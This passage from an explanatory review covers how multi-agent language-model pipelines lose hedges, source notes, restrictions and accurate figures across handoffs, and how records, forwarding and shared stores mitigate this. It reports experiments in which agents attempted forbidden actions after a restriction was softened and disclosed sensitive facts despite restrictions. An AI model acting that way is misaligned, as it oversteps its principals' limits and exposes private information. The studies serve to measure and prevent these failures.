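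The confidence score also has to be accurate, and the next agent has to use it. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that trains agents to give accurate scores and to use the ones they receive. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) proposes recording emotion in an explicit field in stored memories so that different models don't have to infer it from the phrasing, but this proposal is still a hypothesis.

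Many records also include a free-text summary, where tone can drift as in any other prose. An agent usually also has to turn the record back into prose if a person will read it. This step can change the tone, much as the final rewrite in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study made anxious messages sound hopeful. But it is a single restatement, so its bias can't build up over many hops.

### Facts and hedges in the same handoff

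In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring facts and framing together. They wrote 36 workplace exchanges, averaging 29 words, that contained both facts the next agent needed and notes about how to treat the information. Some notes were hedges, such as "not confirmed." Others covered where information came from ("Alex told me this privately"), who could see it or what to leave out of a report.

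A model judge scored how well each fact and note survived one handoff. A preserved item scored 1, a paraphrase 0.75, a weakened version 0.35 and a missing item 0.

| Handoff | GPT-5-mini, facts | GPT-5-mini, notes | DeepSeek-R1-32B, facts | DeepSeek-R1-32B, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Short prose | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Prose with an instruction to keep the notes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
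| Template with separate sections | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Record with typed fields | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| One sentence of at most 25 words | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The typed record kept the notes less well than the simpler template did, even though it had a field for them. The agent still has to record a hedge correctly in that field. The typed record was also the longest format, at 8.5 times the length of the source with GPT-5-mini and 5 times with DeepSeek. The overhead would probably be smaller for an ordinary report, because these exchanges were so short that field names took up much of the space.

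A tight word limit did far more damage than any choice of format. Under the 25-word limit, hedges scored 0.48 with GPT-5-mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek, while notes about where information came from scored 0.29 and 0.08. These figures are rough because the exchanges contained only 14 hedges and 10 source notes. But if a source note is lost, the next agent could treat one person's private remark as common knowledge.

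Wang and colleagues tested whether models drop these notes because they treat them as background. Labeling the same notes as instructions instead of context made no consistent difference.

The experiment also included some handoffs over three hops. When agents recalled only part of the previous message, the score for notes fell between the first hop and the third, by 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek. When agents had the whole message, the decline was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment did not score tone or emphasis, so it covers only part of framing.

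A note can also reach the next agent in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it "a formality," and the next agent tries to send the document.

Sun and colleagues repaired such handoffs by adding four fields: an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person or body that could resolve it, and a safe alternative. They gave two agents 64 damaged handoffs, before and after the repair, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent of runs to none. In a related test, adding only the unmet condition (the missing approval) left the rate at 73.4 percent, whereas adding only the instruction to stop reduced it to zero.

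This contrast arises partly because the experiment's rules required agents to treat an explicit stop as binding and a caveat as non-binding. The researchers also designed the handoffs to put pressure on the original restriction, so the failure rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Still, the experiment shows that a record needs a field for how binding a requirement is to keep "must" distinct from "should".

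### When figures turn into narrative

Converting a record to prose can also hide errors. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed false figures through a financial pipeline of four agents. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the fourth reviewed the narrative without seeing the filings.

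After the first stage, a program altered 346 figures, changing amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims in the output of each stage, also without seeing the filings.

| Stage | False figures that GPT-4o detected |
|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0 percent |
| Calculations | 60.4 percent |
| Narrative | 53.2 percent |
| Reviewed narrative | 50.9 percent |

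Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's costs. A false figure of $71.2 billion, in place of $63.1 billion, is used to calculate an increase of 8.3 percent. In the narrative, the company then faces "significant cost headwinds" because of supply chain disruptions. This adds a judgment and a cause, which make the false figure seem part of a coherent story.

Some of the fall in detection may come from dropped figures rather than from this disguise. The percentages count all 346 figures at every stage, including any that later agents dropped, which GPT-4o could not have found. In a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39 percent of the false figures were missing from the final report.

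Singh and Pawar also tested a program that compared figures with the source material. When it ran after every agent and passed corrections on, 16.2 percent of the false figures survived, compared with 58.4 percent when it ran only at the end. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the tool. But the final check could only report errors, while the earlier ones could correct them, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of timing. The first check caught 75.4 percent of the false figures, and the check between the writer and the reviewer caught 10.7 percent.

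The checks added less than a second per run. The reports scored lower on quality, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for the final check, mainly because agents often removed a wrong figure without inserting the right one.

A program can't look up the correct tone in a filing, because tone has no single correct value. But a developer could check parts of framing the same way, by testing after the first hop whether each hedge and source label is still attached to its claim. Singh and Pawar did not test whether passing the figures in fixed fields would have kept the errors visible.

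### Forwarding text unaltered

Software can copy a message without asking a model to restate it. For *A Study on Information Transmission and Transformation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a student project at the University of Minnesota, Froemming-Aldanondo, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) sent messages through branching networks of 80 agents. Of the ten instructions they tried with GPT-4.1, only copying avoided degradation. In a practical test, all 80 problems could still be solved after agents reworded them. When agents explained the problems instead, only 38 of the 80 led to correct answers, and another 39 lacked necessary information, often a number.

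Companies that make agent software have added ways to forward text. LangChain's framework includes a "supervisor" design, a version of the orchestrator pattern in which only the lead agent can answer the user. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, Fu-Hinthorn (2025) traced most of the design's early failures to the supervisor restating workers' answers, which he compared to a game of telephone. LangChain gave the supervisor a `forward_message` tool, which sends a worker's answer to the user without regenerating it. LangChain also removed clutter from the workers' context and tested different names for the delegation tool.

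Together, these changes improved the benchmark score by nearly 50 percent, but Fu-Hinthorn doesn't report how much came from forwarding. The test also suited forwarding because every question needed only one worker. A reply in the LangChain forum thread *How to make a sub-agent to respond to the user's question* describes other ways to bypass the supervisor's rewrite, such as streaming a worker's text directly to the user.

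Forwarding a worker's report unchanged preserves its hedges, tone and order, along with any slant the worker introduced. It also avoids a final rewrite for a human reader. But if several workers contributed, the user gets several reports.

Quoting selected passages is a compromise because it preserves their wording but still lets the agent choose what to quote. In the outage report, quoting only the passage about the missing review would shift attention to the engineer without changing a word.

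tianpan.co's *The Telephone Game in Your Agent Pipeline* recommends deciding field by field. Software should copy the user's constraints, exact values, decisions with their reasons, and failed approaches, while an agent may summarize the rest. To preserve certainty, the copied fields would also have to include conclusions with their original hedges and sources.

### A store that later agents can read

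With a shared store, an agent saves its full output and passes on a short summary with a reference to the file. A later agent can open the original instead of relying on the summary. If it writes its own message from the original, the chain becomes

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{LLM}(\text{task}, x_0)$$

in place of $\mathrm{LLM}(\text{task}, x_i)$. Every message is then one restatement away from the source. In the earlier invented example, where certainty moved from 2.4 towards an attractor at 4.4, five ordinary hops raised the score to 3.7. If each agent worked from the source, the score would be 2.8 in every message. The bias of a single restatement would remain, but it would not accumulate.

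In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) tested a similar change with 56 small games whose rules the agents had to discover. Eight agents played one round each, and each passed a note of at most 300 characters to the next. In the ordinary chain, an agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own round. In another version, it could also read the records of all earlier rounds before writing, but the 300-character limit still applied.

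Agents in the ordinary chain learned less than a single agent that played all eight rounds and kept its full history. Writing each note from the full records recovered 70 to 82 percent of that loss for the stronger models in the games where the loss was largest. With gpt-6.1-sol, the notes included 47 percent of a game's rules, up from 24 percent. Telling agents to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open made little difference. Agents had to work out the rules they recorded, so the losses reflect failures to understand the rules as well as poor wording. Still, the experiment separates the harm of one short summary from the larger harm of summarizing summaries.

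Some agent systems use shared storage. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes Anthropic's Research feature, in which several Claude agents explore different parts of a question in parallel. According to tianpan.co, these agents save their findings and pass lightweight references to them to the lead agent.

*Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, includes a sample handoff in the form of a short JSON record with a claim, the lines of code that support it, any open questions and the path to the full analysis. According to the slides, repeated summarizing removes source links, qualifiers and open questions first. The slides include no measurements, but this account matches the heavy loss of hedges and source notes that Wang and colleagues found under a word limit.

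A file reference helps only if it leads back to the relevant source. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running computer simulations, agents hand over structured folders that refer to figures and data by path. One agent writes a plan from the problem specification, and another carries out the plan without receiving the specification. If the planner left out a qualification, the second agent would have no source to recover it from. Even an agent with the source may not use it fully, since in earlier experiments access to evidence reduced inherited slant but did not reliably remove it.

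### Costs in tokens, context and privacy

| Design | Tokens | Context length | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | A new message at every hop | Short if the agent summarizes | A restriction may disappear while the sensitive fact remains |
| Prose that keeps every fact | A new, often longer message at every hop | Grows with the number of facts | Sensitive facts travel even if the next agent doesn't need them |
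| Fixed-field record | Field names and sometimes extra reasoning | Predictable, but empty or unneeded fields take up space | Each fact can have its own list of permitted readers |
| Forwarding | Little new text, but the next agent must read the whole message | Grows with each forwarded message | The recipient sees everything in the message |
| Shared store | Short references, plus the cost of opening files | Small until an agent opens a file | Depends on who can open which files |

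Having several agents read the same long text can use more tokens than summarizing it once. If five agents each read the 2,000-token order history in Anthropic's customer-support example, they process 10,000 tokens, compared with 500 if each reads a 100-token summary. Long messages also take up more of each agent's context window.

In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) compared ways of passing on an agent's output, from the full text to the conclusion alone. No approach was best in every setting, and passing on the full text used many tokens without giving the best results. They then designed a record with three fields: the action taken or needed, the evidence behind it and the result. On one set of questions with Qwen3-32B, a system using this record needed 4,821 tokens per problem and scored 61.5 for accuracy, while one that kept the full message history needed 8,857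 tokens and scored 50.1. The record leaves out the agent's deliberation, which saves tokens but may remove signs of doubt. The researchers measured answers to tasks, so their results don't show whether it did.

A large handoff can also reduce total token use. In the coding experiments of *Handoff Debt* (2026), an agent that received the complete record of its predecessor's work started with a long prompt but often used fewer tokens overall, because it had less to rediscover. However, replaying the full history becomes impractical in longer tasks, according to the paper.

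Privacy depends on how precisely the handoff states a restriction. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a sensitive fact with no restriction, it disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 outputs. Adding "use discretion" reduced this only to 35, while "please consider not disclosing" reduced it to 6. A field listing the permitted readers of each fact eliminated the disclosures, but the researchers had supplied the correct lists, and when they reversed them, disclosures returned to 44.

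A single GPT-5-mini agent that read the original exchange, including all the restrictions, disclosed sensitive information in 20 of 48 outputs, compared with 2 of 48 when it received a handoff with an explicit restriction. A shared store therefore needs software-enforced access controls, because an agent may disclose information even after reading a restriction against it.
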